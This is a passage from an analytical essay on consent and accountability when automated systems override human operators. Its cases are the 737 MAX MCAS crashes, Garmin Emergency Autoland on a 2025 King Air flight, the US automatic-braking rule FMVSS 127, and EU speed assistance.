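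Boeing also had a commercial reason, which was to let pilots of the older 737 qualify on the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required such training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that there was a plan within Boeing to downplay MCAS and that the company rejected an indicator light for the function. The Ethiopian captain's training on the differences between the two models was computer-based.

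Pilots also lacked a message that older 737s could show when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing intended to keep it on the MAX, but the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017 but planned to wait until 2020 to correct it because it did not consider the message necessary for safety. Lion Air's aircraft did not have the message. It would have pointed the crew to the fault behind their other alarms, though it would not have given them any action to take.

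In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, Boeing described the symptoms in a bulletin to airlines and told pilots to use the cutout switches. It added that pilots could first use electric trim to reduce the force on the column, but did not require this. A message a few days later named MCAS. The NTSB relies on these documents in disputing the Ethiopian finding that crews lacked information about MCAS, noting that every operator had received this information four months before the second crash.

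The Ethiopian crew's use of the cutout switches suggests that some of this information had reached them. They may have known enough to stop MCAS, but not enough to do it safely. This is hard to treat as informed consent, because the most important detail was presented only as an option.

### Who answered for the crashes

At first much of the blame fell on the pilots. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that the crews had not completely followed the company's procedures. Indonesia's air accident investigators spread responsibility more widely, listing nine contributing factors in their final report. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises their conclusion: Boeing set off the chain of events, but the crash would not have happened without other failures.

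Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash almost entirely to MCAS. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes their finding that the cause was repeated nose-down commands resulting from a false sensor reading. American and French investigators objected, and AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* says the American comments responded to a report that denied the airline or its pilots were at all responsible. The NTSB also concluded that a bird had probably knocked off the sensor's vane, while the Ethiopian investigators pointed to earlier electrical and flight control faults on the aircraft. Boeing had chosen to let one sensor move the stabiliser, even if a bird did break that sensor.

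In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. In a deferred prosecution agreement, the department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the families of people killed in the crashes, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty.

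The charge concerned what Boeing had concealed from a regulator, not what its software had done to pilots. But in October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the passengers' families were representatives of crime victims, reasoning that without the deception pilots would have received adequate training and the crashes would not have happened.

Forkner was the only individual the department charged. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat, much as a pilot can become a moral crumple zone for a machine's designers. A Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022.

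The case against the company reopened after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024. The Justice Department decided Boeing had breached the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the department instead offered a non-prosecution agreement under which Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including another $444.5 million for the families. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He thought the agreement did not secure enough accountability but concluded he had no power to refuse the dismissal. Families then asked a federal appeals court to revive the prosecution.

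Boeing made a clearer admission in the civil cases. In November 2021 it accepted liability for compensatory damages in the Ethiopian cases and did not blame the pilots, while the families gave up their claims to punitive damages. Most families from both crashes settled. The first jury verdict came in November 2025, when a federal jury in Chicago awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant. Because Boeing had already accepted liability, the jury decided only the amount, and no trial examined what individuals at the company had known.

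### What the redesign gave back to pilots

Boeing announced three changes to MCAS in 2019. It acts only if both sensors agree, it acts only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overrule it with the control column. The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after requiring the new software, a working sensor-disagreement message, revised checklists and simulator training.

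Comparing the sensors makes a false intervention less likely, but does not help a pilot once one occurs. The other two changes restore the pilot's ability to revoke MCAS's control. Because MCAS acts only once, a pilot's correction no longer triggers another push. Its movement is also limited, so pulling back, which both crews did immediately, is enough to keep control even if the pilot never finds the right switch.

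Pilots can now read about MCAS in their manuals and practise with it in a simulator. Those who have done both can reasonably count as having agreed to fly with it.

These changes apply to only one aircraft. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the original MAX complied with the regulations, and staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as evidence that the regulations themselves were inadequate. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The Act also directs the FAA to require safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times.

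The effect of the second requirement depends on how manufacturers measure those times. A pilot in a quiet simulator who knows that the stabiliser is about to move may well respond in four seconds. In 2019 the NTSB had already urged the FAA to address the assumptions about pilots and the way cockpits present several alarms at once, because a crew's response to one failure depends on everything else the failure sets off.

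## Garmin Autoland and the pilots who let it land

On 20 December 2025, a system called Emergency Autoland took control of an aircraft over Colorado. Unlike the 737 MAX crews, who fought an override they could not safely stop, the two pilots could have taken back control by pressing one button. They did not press it, and Autoland picked an airport, flew there and landed. Although both pilots were conscious, a synthetic voice on the radio reported that they were incapacitated.

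Autoland kept control only because the pilots did nothing to end the override, which is about as close as aviation has come to implied consent with explicit revocation. Garmin, an American maker of cockpit electronics, had designed the system for people who could not make that choice. The Air Current traces the idea to October 1999, when a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure. Its pilots did not answer controllers for nearly four hours before it crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard.

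### How silence starts the system

The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice from the year of the first certifications, 2020, lists three ways in which Autoland can start:

- **The button.** A pilot or passenger presses it.
- **Loss of cabin pressure.** A function called Emergency Descent Mode first brings the aircraft down to thicker air. Autoland then checks whether the pilot responds, and starts if she does not.
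- **Erratic flying.** The system levels the aircraft and makes the same check.

On some aircraft, long pilot inactivity can also start Autoland. The system displays a message to check whether the pilot is alert, and she presses a key to confirm, according to *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a working paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations (IFATCA). The aircraft's manufacturer sets the waiting time, which can differ between day and night.

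Everyone aboard has a short time to cancel before Autoland begins to steer. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) lists this time as up to ten seconds after someone presses the button and two minutes after an automatic start. In its account of a King Air demonstration, Twin & Turbine (2023) reports that Autoland starts if the pilot does nothing for one minute after the emergency descent. The figures may differ because manufacturers configure the system differently.

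Other aircraft also intervene when pilots do not respond. IFATCA reports that the Airbus A350 descends automatically if the crew does not react within 15 seconds of a pressure alert. Such a short wait is easy to defend because pilots who were alert would want to descend anyway, so wrongly assuming they are incapacitated does little harm. Landing at an airport they did not choose is a much larger intervention and justifies a longer wait. Even two minutes of silence is imperfect evidence of incapacitation, though, since pilots may be too busy putting on masks and looking for a fault to answer a prompt.

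### From activation to a stopped aircraft

Once Autoland is active, it works through these steps:

1. **Alerting.** It sets the transponder to the emergency code 7700, broadcasts a mayday call and notifies Garmin by satellite.
2. **Waiting.** It flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless terrain is close, so that controllers can move other aircraft.
3. **Choosing.** It ranks airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's remaining range if that is shorter. The ranking takes account of things like runway length, wind, weather and terrain. The runway must have a published approach that uses satellite navigation, and the system is unlikely to choose an airport that handles more than 15 million passengers a year.
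4. **Flying.** It follows a route that avoids known terrain and, if it receives weather data, storms. Near the destination it repeats its intentions on the airport's own frequency.
5. **Landing.** It uses satellite positions and a radio altimeter to judge the approach, raises the nose before touchdown, keeps to the centreline and brakes to a stop. On some aircraft it then shuts down the engines.

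Autoland does not detect other aircraft, or people and equipment on the runway, and it does not follow controllers' instructions. If it loses the satellite signal, the aircraft flies straight ahead until the signal returns. The Civil Aviation Authority adds that Autoland will not break off a landing and climb away (a "go-around"), even if something is blocking the runway.

Autoland will not follow a TCAS resolution advisory either, according to the same notice. Another crew could therefore follow its half of a coordinated manoeuvre while the aircraft under Autoland did not follow the other half, as happened between two human crews over Überlingen. IFATCA's paper states that the aircraft can comply with these advisories, but the British notice is more credible on this point, especially as the FAA also says that TCAS is not linked to Autoland.

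To cancel Autoland, the pilot presses the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot key on the panel. Unlike 737 MAX crews, the pilot doesn't need great strength or a particular sequence of switches. King Air Magazine (2025) says the display confirms the cancellation and shows passengers how to restart Autoland if someone cancelled it by accident.

### The flight from Aspen

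The aircraft was a King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop built in 1984 and fitted with Autoland in February 2025. Its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, was moving it from Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes the company's account that the aircraft rapidly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet and that the pilots immediately put on their oxygen masks. Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and the system steered the aircraft toward Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

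The synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. Another pilot in the area, Ryan Barstad, heard one of the crew say on the emergency frequency, through what sounded like an oxygen mask, that they had lost pressure. The tower controller described the King Air to others as an aircraft without a radio. He cleared it to land on any runway, "if you can hear me". It landed at about 2:20 p.m., and nobody was hurt.

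Chris Townsley, the operator's chief executive, later said that the crew had deliberately left Autoland on. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. He also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing)" way Garmin's emergency systems work. According to his statement, the pilots acted under the emergency authority of section 91.3, monitored the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

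The unexplained loss of pressure is the best of these reasons. Twin & Turbine describes another King Air B200 whose windshield cracked at 27,000 feet in 2007. The crew released the cabin pressure, not realising they had turned off their oxygen supply before the flight. They passed out and came round only when the aircraft had fallen to 7,800 feet. Pilots who have just put on masks cannot be certain the masks will keep working, so it is useful to leave Autoland active in case they pass out.

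Cloud, ice and mountains are weaker reasons for two trained pilots to leave Autoland on, since they could presumably have cancelled it and used the ordinary autopilot. An anonymous commenter on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* argues that the crew should have turned west, towards lower ground, and descended almost immediately. Instead, the commenter says, Autoland kept an unpressurised aircraft high while it crossed the mountains. Nobody has verified the commenter's altitudes and timings, but the objection shows that by letting Autoland choose the airport, the crew also gave up control over how long they would depend on their masks.

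The FAA said it was investigating, and the NTSB said it was gathering information to decide whether to investigate, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. Neither agency appears to have published findings since, so most of what is known about the crew's reasoning comes from their employer.

### Certified for pilots who cannot fly

Airliners have landed themselves in fog for decades using Category III autoland systems, which need two or three sets of critical equipment on the aircraft and special equipment at the airport. Airliner designers also aim for no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Phil Straub, an executive vice president at Garmin, told The Air Current that meeting such standards in full would have kept Autoland out of most small aircraft.

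Garmin argued for lower requirements because Autoland would act only after what Straub called a "post-catastrophic" event. An aircraft that has lost its only pilot will probably crash, so even an imperfect system greatly improves the chance of survival. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, largely agreed. Straub would not say which requirements they had relaxed.

The argument changes when the pilots are awake. Let r be the probability that Autoland would crash if nobody intervened, and m the probability that the pilots would notice the problem and recover in time. Let c be the probability that they would crash if they cancelled Autoland and flew the aircraft themselves. Leaving it on is safer when:

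r × (1 − m) < c

Unconscious pilots can't catch any of Autoland's failures, so m is zero, and the chance of a crash without it, c, is close to one. Almost any failure rate r is then good enough. Suppose instead that Autoland would crash once in 1,000 landings and a conscious crew in the same emergency once in 5,000. With these invented numbers, the crew should leave Autoland on only if they would catch more than 80% of its failures. The case for leaving it on is stronger if the crew might pass out, which raises c, and weaker if they have poor information about the system, which lowers m.

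The official limits on Autoland's use leave this situation unclear. The King Air's flight manual supplement restricts it to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation". In *Emergency Autoland*, an article for EASA, Franklin (2021) says that pilots should not use it when they are fully capable of landing. But the FAA told The Air Current that partly incapacitated pilots may activate it and that the prohibition applies "unless there is an emergency", which allows more than the manual does. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* goes further and describes Autoland as a tool for emergencies other than pilot incapacitation.

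A clear-headed crew in a real emergency falls between these descriptions. Townsley's appeal to emergency authority supports the crew's decision only to the extent that the emergency made Autoland necessary. The argument is good if they needed Autoland in case they passed out, but less convincing if they could have flown the approach safely and used Autoland for convenience.

### Whether leaving it on was consent

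Garmin's software treats a lack of response as a sign that the pilots cannot respond. Buffalo River Aviation says its pilots did not respond because they had decided to let the system continue. The software cannot distinguish between the two situations, so it wrongly broadcast that the pilots were incapacitated.

No one asked the pilots for consent before Autoland engaged, although they had time to cancel it, so their consent is easier to infer from what they did afterwards. They knew that Autoland was flying, they had oxygen, and they had many minutes in which they could have ended the override with one finger. Letting it continue under those conditions is much better evidence of agreement than anything the first 737 MAX crew did, because that crew did not know that MCAS existed.

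The fact that the pilots left the button alone is still not conclusive evidence of consent, because pilots who had frozen would also have left it alone. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current reported on the flight. The critic writing beneath Ryan's article suggests that they were conscious but that fear or poor training may have left them unable to take over. Nothing in the public accounts establishes this, but an outside observer could not have ruled it out during the flight.

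A separate key could let pilots indicate that they were alert and wanted Autoland to continue, and the radio message could then include this. As IFATCA describes the inactivity prompt, a pilot who confirms that she is alert stops Autoland from starting. She has no equivalent way to say that she is alert but wants its help. The new key would make implied consent explicit with few drawbacks, although a pilot short of oxygen might press it without understanding what it meant.

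### An all-or-nothing choice

The pilots could either leave Autoland in full control or take back full control themselves. If they left it on, they could not choose the airport or the route, and they lost the use of most radio frequencies. Max Trescott, a pilot flying nearby, recorded one of the crew saying that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz. Someone else on the radio told them, "It's not going to let you switch unless you cancel the Autoland."

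This made the false report of incapacitation harder to correct. IFATCA points out that in many places controllers do not have to listen to the emergency frequency, and some cannot. The Civil Aviation Authority tells controllers to assume a medical emergency whenever Autoland is active. A crew that is well enough to talk may therefore be unable to tell the controller that they are not incapacitated.

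Garmin designed Autoland with passengers in mind. Straub said that the company worried about "frantic passengers trying to do things they shouldn't do", so it gave them a touchscreen that keeps their hands away from the flight controls and the disconnect button. Garmin thought less about what a conscious pilot might want. If a passenger had been alone at the controls of the King Air, the fixed radio frequency would have been a sensible precaution against mistuning.

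Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation policy and certification, told The Air Current that automating every task needed for a function is usually safer than splitting the tasks between a person and a machine, because it reduces the errors that arise when the two interact. For example, the pilots of an Air Inter Airbus A320 that crashed in 1992, killing 87 people, had probably entered a command while the autopilot was in the wrong mode.

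Dietrich makes a good argument for keeping control of the flight path in one place, but it does not justify tying the radio to that control, because changing a frequency does not turn the aircraft or alter its descent. Garmin could keep flight-path control all-or-nothing and still give an alert pilot a normal radio, perhaps after she pressed the key confirming that she was awake.

Even so, the crew over Colorado could have refused Autoland, so the choice was not unfair in that sense. If they had cancelled it, they would still have been two qualified pilots with a working aircraft, though with more to do. The coarseness of the choice matters more for what they consented to. By leaving Autoland on, they accepted its landing, but it would be a stretch to say they agreed to a broadcast that misreported their condition.

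### What a supervising pilot must be told

Townsley said the pilots were ready to take over, but they would first have had to recognise a malfunction. The approved manual supplement gave them little help with this. The Air Current found that the supplement describes Autoland only in general terms and does not mention that the system cannot go around. It covers faults before departure or after an unintended activation, but not what might go wrong while a pilot is watching Autoland fly.

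Some of the missing facts were public. The British Civil Aviation Authority's notice included the lack of a go-around, but an American crew had no particular reason to read it. The FAA's notice listed other limits, but for pilots who might encounter an aircraft under Autoland rather than those aboard it. Garmin and aircraft manufacturers have produced videos and online courses. The Air Current could not determine how many operators, if any, had developed formal training or procedures for pilots who supervise the system.

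From Autoland's known limits, one can work out much of what such a pilot needs:

- **A blocked runway.** She must know that she has to cancel and climb away herself, and by what height she must decide.
- **Other traffic.** She has to keep a lookout. If her aircraft has TCAS II, she must also be ready to disconnect Autoland to follow a resolution advisory.
- **Lost satellite signal.** She needs to know that the aircraft will fly straight on, since this could look like part of the plan.
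- **Taking over.** She should have practised cancelling at different stages, so that the power setting, the flaps or the pull on the controls does not surprise her.
- **Failures.** She needs to know which faults will produce an alert and which she has to notice for herself.

The Ethiopian crew's use of the cutout switches showed that knowing where the off switch is does not meet this standard. Autoland is much easier to cancel than MCAS, but a pilot who cancels it just above a blocked runway still has very little time to save the aircraft.

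Brandon Suarez, a vice president at Reliable Robotics, asks, more generally, "what is the information or capability that you have to give to an individual" before holding them accountable. His company is developing an autopilot that will work from taxi to landing, supervised by a pilot who will at first be aboard and eventually on the ground. Because the autopilot is for normal flights, the company is designing it to meet ordinary safety requirements for small aircraft as well as the existing autoland standards. Suarez says much of the work is on the interface the pilot uses to understand and command the aircraft.

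Garmin's Straub said, "I think we're learning from this event," and the company said it would use real activations to look for improvements. The FAA said its response might include changes to training and procedures. Both would be useful, but a revised manual would be the quickest remedy for pilots who already have Autoland in their aircraft.

### Who would have answered for a crash

The Air Current judged that the pilots "almost certainly would have been faulted" for using Autoland if the landing had gone wrong, whether or not they had the information to supervise it. That prediction seems right, because the pilots were conscious, the manual restricted Autoland to cases of pilot incapacitation, and the disconnect button was within reach. In its statement, Buffalo River Aviation also stressed the pilots' authority, although it hinted at a criticism of Garmin by mentioning the system's all-or-nothing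 design.

It is too simple as a judgement about who *should* be held accountable. Suppose a vehicle had been standing on the runway and the King Air had hit it. If the pilots could see the vehicle and knew that Autoland would not go around, they would deserve much of the blame for failing to cancel the landing. If no one had told them about this limit, they might reasonably have waited a few seconds for the aircraft to climb. Garmin and the FAA would then have to explain why the approved manual omitted the limit, and the operator would have to explain its training.

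Garmin could reply that it never meant Autoland for conscious pilots. That is a fair defence against a complaint that Autoland is less reliable than an airliner's system, but a poorer excuse for an incomplete manual. Autoland starts automatically after a loss of pressure, and pilots who get their masks on in time will still be conscious when it does. Franklin's article even presents the ability to take back control after recovering as an advantage, so designers and regulators had some reason to expect an alert person in the pilot's seat.

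Controllers also face an accountability problem, since they must keep other aircraft away from one that does not follow their instructions. IFATCA argues that they should not be held accountable for a loss of separation caused by a system whose behaviour follows no international standard and which they have not been adequately trained to handle. SOLO, a European research project led by Airbus, is studying how controllers should handle automatic landings after incapacitation. Its advisory meetings have not settled who is responsible for separation. In its simulations, one team tested stopping other runway traffic when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles away, while another suggested 50. The larger distance gives more protection to an aircraft that cannot go around, but delays more of the other traffic.

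### One landing and 2,500 aircraft

In October 2026 Garmin announced that more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reports that they span more than 15 models and that nearly 250 had the system installed after delivery. In mid-2024 the Civil Aviation Authority had counted just over 800 new aircraft with it. The first twin-engine jets with Autoland followed in 2026.

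Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts one recorded activation, the King Air's. Garmin more carefully calls it the first use "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency". Autoland had already activated in September 2024, when an unidentified object struck a Cirrus Vision Jet approaching Austin, Texas. The pilot reported that the strike triggered the system. Preliminary data showed two activations of ten seconds each, and the pilot landed the aircraft himself.

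A single successful landing provides almost no evidence of reliability. If Autoland failed half the time, its first attempt would still have had a 50% chance of success. Garmin's flight tests are better evidence. The King Air landing is also a doubtful example of lives saved, since its pilots say they could have taken over. It does show that the parts of the system can work together outside a test, on an old aircraft retrofitted with it.

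The Air Current compares Autoland with the parachute that Cirrus, a maker of light aircraft, introduced in 1998 to lower the whole aircraft to the ground. Cirrus credits the parachute with saving 270 lives since its first real deployment in 2002. Some of the pilots who used it might have been able to land normally, so the figure may include people who would have survived anyway. Other pilots also criticised those who used the parachute, but its use has since become normal. Dietrich expects the King Air's landing to help normalise the use of automated systems like Autoland.

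Deploying the parachute is clearer evidence of consent than an Autoland activation, because someone has to decide to deploy it, while Autoland can start without a decision. A pilot who changes her mind can cancel Autoland, but she cannot go back to normal flight once the parachute opens.

Acceptance could also shift blame from pilots who leave Autoland on to pilots who cancel it. At present, a capable pilot who leaves it on has to explain why she did not fly the aircraft. If successful landings accumulate and leaving it on becomes the expected response to a loss of cabin pressure, a pilot who cancels it and then crashes will have to explain that decision. She would still have the legal right to cancel it, but doing so would put her reputation, and perhaps her licence, at greater risk.

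## Automatic braking and speed limiters that drivers can switch off

A pilot can cancel Autoland at any moment by pressing a button. European law similarly lets drivers switch off speed assistance, which warns them or holds the car back when they reach the speed limit. American regulators have decided that drivers should have no button to switch off automatic emergency braking. Each system is on when the driver starts the car, and she agrees to it, if at all, by driving off.

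### What the American braking standard requires

In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, adopted FMVSS 127, a standard for automatic braking on new cars and light trucks. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a car to give an audible and visual warning of an impending crash and then brake by itself, for vehicles ahead at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h and for pedestrians at up to 73 km/h. In track tests, it must not touch a stationary car when approaching at up to 80 km/h if the driver does not brake, or at up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too gently.

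NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives and mitigate 24,321 injuries a year.

The standard also tests for false interventions. In one test, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover holes during road repairs. The car fails if its automatic system adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. The limit is fairly generous, since a car braking at just under 0.25 g loses almost 9 km/h every second.

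Manufacturers may not fit a control that puts the braking system into a mode where it no longer meets these requirements. The standard makes three kinds of exception:

- **Police vehicles.** A manufacturer may provide a secure off switch that works only in vehicles owned by a law enforcement agency.
- **Towing and off-road driving.** The system may switch off when the driver selects "tow mode" or low-range four-wheel drive.
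- **Conflicting systems.** It may switch off when another system on the vehicle would interfere with it.

It must come back on each time the driver starts the car, unless she left the car in low-range four-wheel drive.

These rules prevent a driver from refusing automatic braking in advance, but they do not cover overruling it once it has begun. In the tests, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning and steers almost straight ahead. A car could therefore pass whether or not pressing the accelerator hard would stop the braking. The standard seems to let manufacturers choose between soft and hard protection, although that choice matters more than the off switch to a driver whose car brakes for no reason on a motorway.

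### Why the regulator refused an off switch

Many carmakers and suppliers asked NHTSA to follow UN Regulation 152, which lets drivers switch off automatic braking if this takes at least two deliberate actions and the system turns back on the next time the car starts. They argued that false braking annoys customers, and that automatic braking can be dangerous on racetracks, in parades or when a car is towing a trailer without brakes.

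NHTSA replied that nobody had shown a safety need for a dedicated switch or explained why one would not reduce the benefits of automatic braking. It wanted manufacturers to make cars detect trailers and snowploughs and switch the braking off automatically, and to solve false braking through better engineering. It treated police differently because they sometimes hit a suspect's car on purpose or drive in tight formation.

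Volkswagen then produced data from more than 30,000 cars and 12 million trips on how often European drivers switched off automatic braking. Drivers switched it off on fewer than 0.005% of trips, and only 0.2% of the cars had it switched off more than ten times. NHTSA was not persuaded. It replied in November 2024, in a second document with the same title as the first, that European roads and driving habits differ from American ones.

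The United States and Europe do differ, but the difference would have to be very large to matter. Automatic braking saves 362 lives each year. If Americans switched it off on 0.005% of trips, the European rate, and those trips were as dangerous as any others, about one more person would die every 55 years. If they switched it off on 1% of trips, 200 times the European rate, three or four more people would die each year. The trips might be more dangerous than average, since someone planning to race on a public road has a reason to switch the braking off. NHTSA did not offer its own estimate.

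Volkswagen's data also weakens the carmakers' case a little, because a switch that hardly anyone uses cannot be essential to many people. The better argument for the switch, which Hyundai's American technical centre made to NHTSA, is that a few drivers will have unusual needs that neither the regulator nor the manufacturer foresaw.

Without a switch for automatic braking, some drivers will find worse ways to turn it off. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, warned that a driver might turn off stability control, which helps to prevent skids, because that was the only way to turn off the braking. NHTSA answered that manufacturers decide whether the two go off together, and that the braking must come back on the next time the car starts. Owners could also disconnect the system themselves, which would leave it off until someone reconnected it. The federal ban on disabling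 safety equipment covers manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses, but not owners.

### A proposal to wait until 2031

The standard is due to apply to most new vehicles from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031, with small manufacturers following a year later. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule, even though the agency's press release is titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

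NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that automatic braking technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests on 2025 models showed that cars still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking and the danger of unexpected braking. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), by the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown, had already described carmakers as in limbo because of litigation and a regulatory freeze.

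Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group found it odd that the same government was hurrying to put driverless cars on the road, since these also depend on automatic braking.

The request for data is the most useful part of the proposal, because a regulator that forbids an off switch needs to know how often drivers would have had good reason to use it. In 2024, however, NHTSA treated false braking as a problem for the makers of weaker systems and dismissed customers' dissatisfaction as theoretical.

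### Who pays for false braking

In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating reports that Honda CR-Vs and Accords were braking automatically with nothing in front of them. When it upgraded the investigation in 2024, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints about cars from the 2017 to 2022 model years. Reports from all sources, including Honda, covered 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* describes a second investigation, into two other Honda models.

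Honda suggested that some customers did not adequately understand the system and its limitations, according to *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, a summary on the website CarComplaints. Owners described taking their cars to dealers who could not reproduce the fault, or who said that the braking was normal. Both sides may be partly right, because a system can work as designed and still brake when the driver can see that the road is clear. But an owner has no good way to find out whether the system malfunctioned or worked as designed.

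Owners also sued. In April 2026 Honda welcomed a jury's decision in the case and said the allegations did not reflect how the system commonly performed (Miami Herald, 2026). That July the company issued new braking software for 2018–20 Accords and 2017–19 CR-Vs. Honda's bulletin, *Product Update* (2026), acknowledges "a condition that may affect" the system's operation. In a notice about the same software, Honda presents it as a way to "enhance driver experience" by changing when and how much the car slows itself.

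The remedy came more than four years after the investigation began. Until then, owners and their insurers presumably paid for most of the damage, and some owners stopped driving their cars.

The Miami Herald reported that these owners could have turned the system off with a button. An owner who keeps the braking on after several false alarms has in some sense consented to the risk. That reasoning doesn't cover the first false alarm, though, or a driver behind, who couldn't turn the system off. Owners who do turn it off to avoid its faults also lose its protection.

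Under FMVSS 127, makers of new cars could no longer argue that a driver accepted the automatic braking's mistakes by leaving it on, because the law would force her to. The manufacturer should therefore answer for more of those mistakes. NHTSA would have to answer for the decision not to let drivers switch the braking off, which is a good reason to collect the data before the rule takes effect.

### Speed assistance in the European Union

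Intelligent speed assistance reads road signs or a digital map to find the speed limit and reacts when the driver exceeds it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) contains the technical requirements, and every new car sold in the EU has had to have the system since 2024. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels, listed the forms of feedback that the draft regulation allowed:

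1. a visual warning, followed by a sound;
2. a visual warning, followed by a vibrating accelerator pedal or one that pushes back against the driver's foot;
3. a pedal that pushes back, with no other warning;
4. a speed control function, which stops the car from accelerating past the limit.

A speed assistance system that only flashes and beeps does not override the driver. An accelerator pedal that pushes back and a speed control function that cuts engine power at the limit are soft protections, because the driver can overrule them. ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* explains that drivers can overrule the power cut by pressing further down on the accelerator. By law, drivers must be able to overrule every type of system and switch it off for the rest of the journey. It turns back on the next time they start the car.

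This is implied consent with explicit revocation, written into law for millions of drivers. In some ways it is a good form of consent. The driver can override the system for a few seconds to finish overtaking, or switch it off for a whole journey if it keeps misreading signs. She also learns that the system is there because it reacts every time she speeds, whereas the pilots of the first 737 MAX to crash did not know MCAS existed.

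The weak point in the argument from consent is that the system turns back on each time the car starts. Someone who switches it off every morning for a year has refused it about as clearly as anyone can, yet the next morning the law again treats her as agreeing. By then lawmakers are relying on a default they hope she will sometimes forget to change, rather than on consent inferred from what she does. The danger that speeding poses to other people may justify that default, but her consent does not.

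Drivers are probably more likely to switch off a system that bothers them often. ETSC cites a survey by ACEA, the European carmakers' association, which put the chance of a driver turning off an audible warning at 90%. Drivers may not do what they tell a survey, but that figure is far higher than Volkswagen's 0.005% of trips for emergency braking. Emergency braking does nothing on most journeys, while a speed warning may sound several times on the way to work.

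ETSC wanted the final regulation to leave out the acoustic warning and the vibrating pedal, which it considered ineffective. It also wanted drivers to go through a sequence of actions to switch the system off, so that they would not confuse switching it off with briefly overruling it. ETSC complains in *Intelligent Speed Assistance set for launch on all new EU vehicle types* that the EU allowed a weaker option after heavy industry pressure. If ACEA's survey is right, carmakers can meet the law with a feature that most of their customers will turn off.

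ETSC, a campaign group, estimates that systems that cut engine power could reduce road deaths by 20%, but this must depend on how many drivers leave the system on. There is better evidence that such systems reduce speed. In British field trials between 2004 and 2006, a limiter that drivers could override reduced excessive speeding and narrowed the spread of speeds. But the drivers knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them less willing to override the limiter.

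The driver remains accountable. The European Commission describes speed assistance as "an assisting function" and the driver as "always in full control" of the car's speed. If the car misses a sign and shows 90 km/h on a 70 km/h road, a driver who follows it will presumably get the fine. Holding her responsible is reasonable as long as she can see the signs and overrule the car, but it gives manufacturers little reason to make the system read signs accurately.

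### Limiters that a court orders

Some American states have begun to require speed limiters that drivers cannot refuse or switch off. Since July 2026, a Virginia law passed in 2025 has allowed judges to order one for a driver convicted of reckless driving at more than 100 mph. Washington State also passed a law in 2025, due to take effect in January 2029, for drivers who lose their licences for excessive speeding. In Virginia, tampering with the device is a crime.

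A driver may prefer a limiter to losing her licence, but she makes that choice under threat, and the order is based on her conviction rather than her consent. A conviction is a stronger basis for intervening than most of the triggers in earlier cases, because a court has heard evidence about what she did, while an aircraft's computer may be relying on a single faulty sensor.

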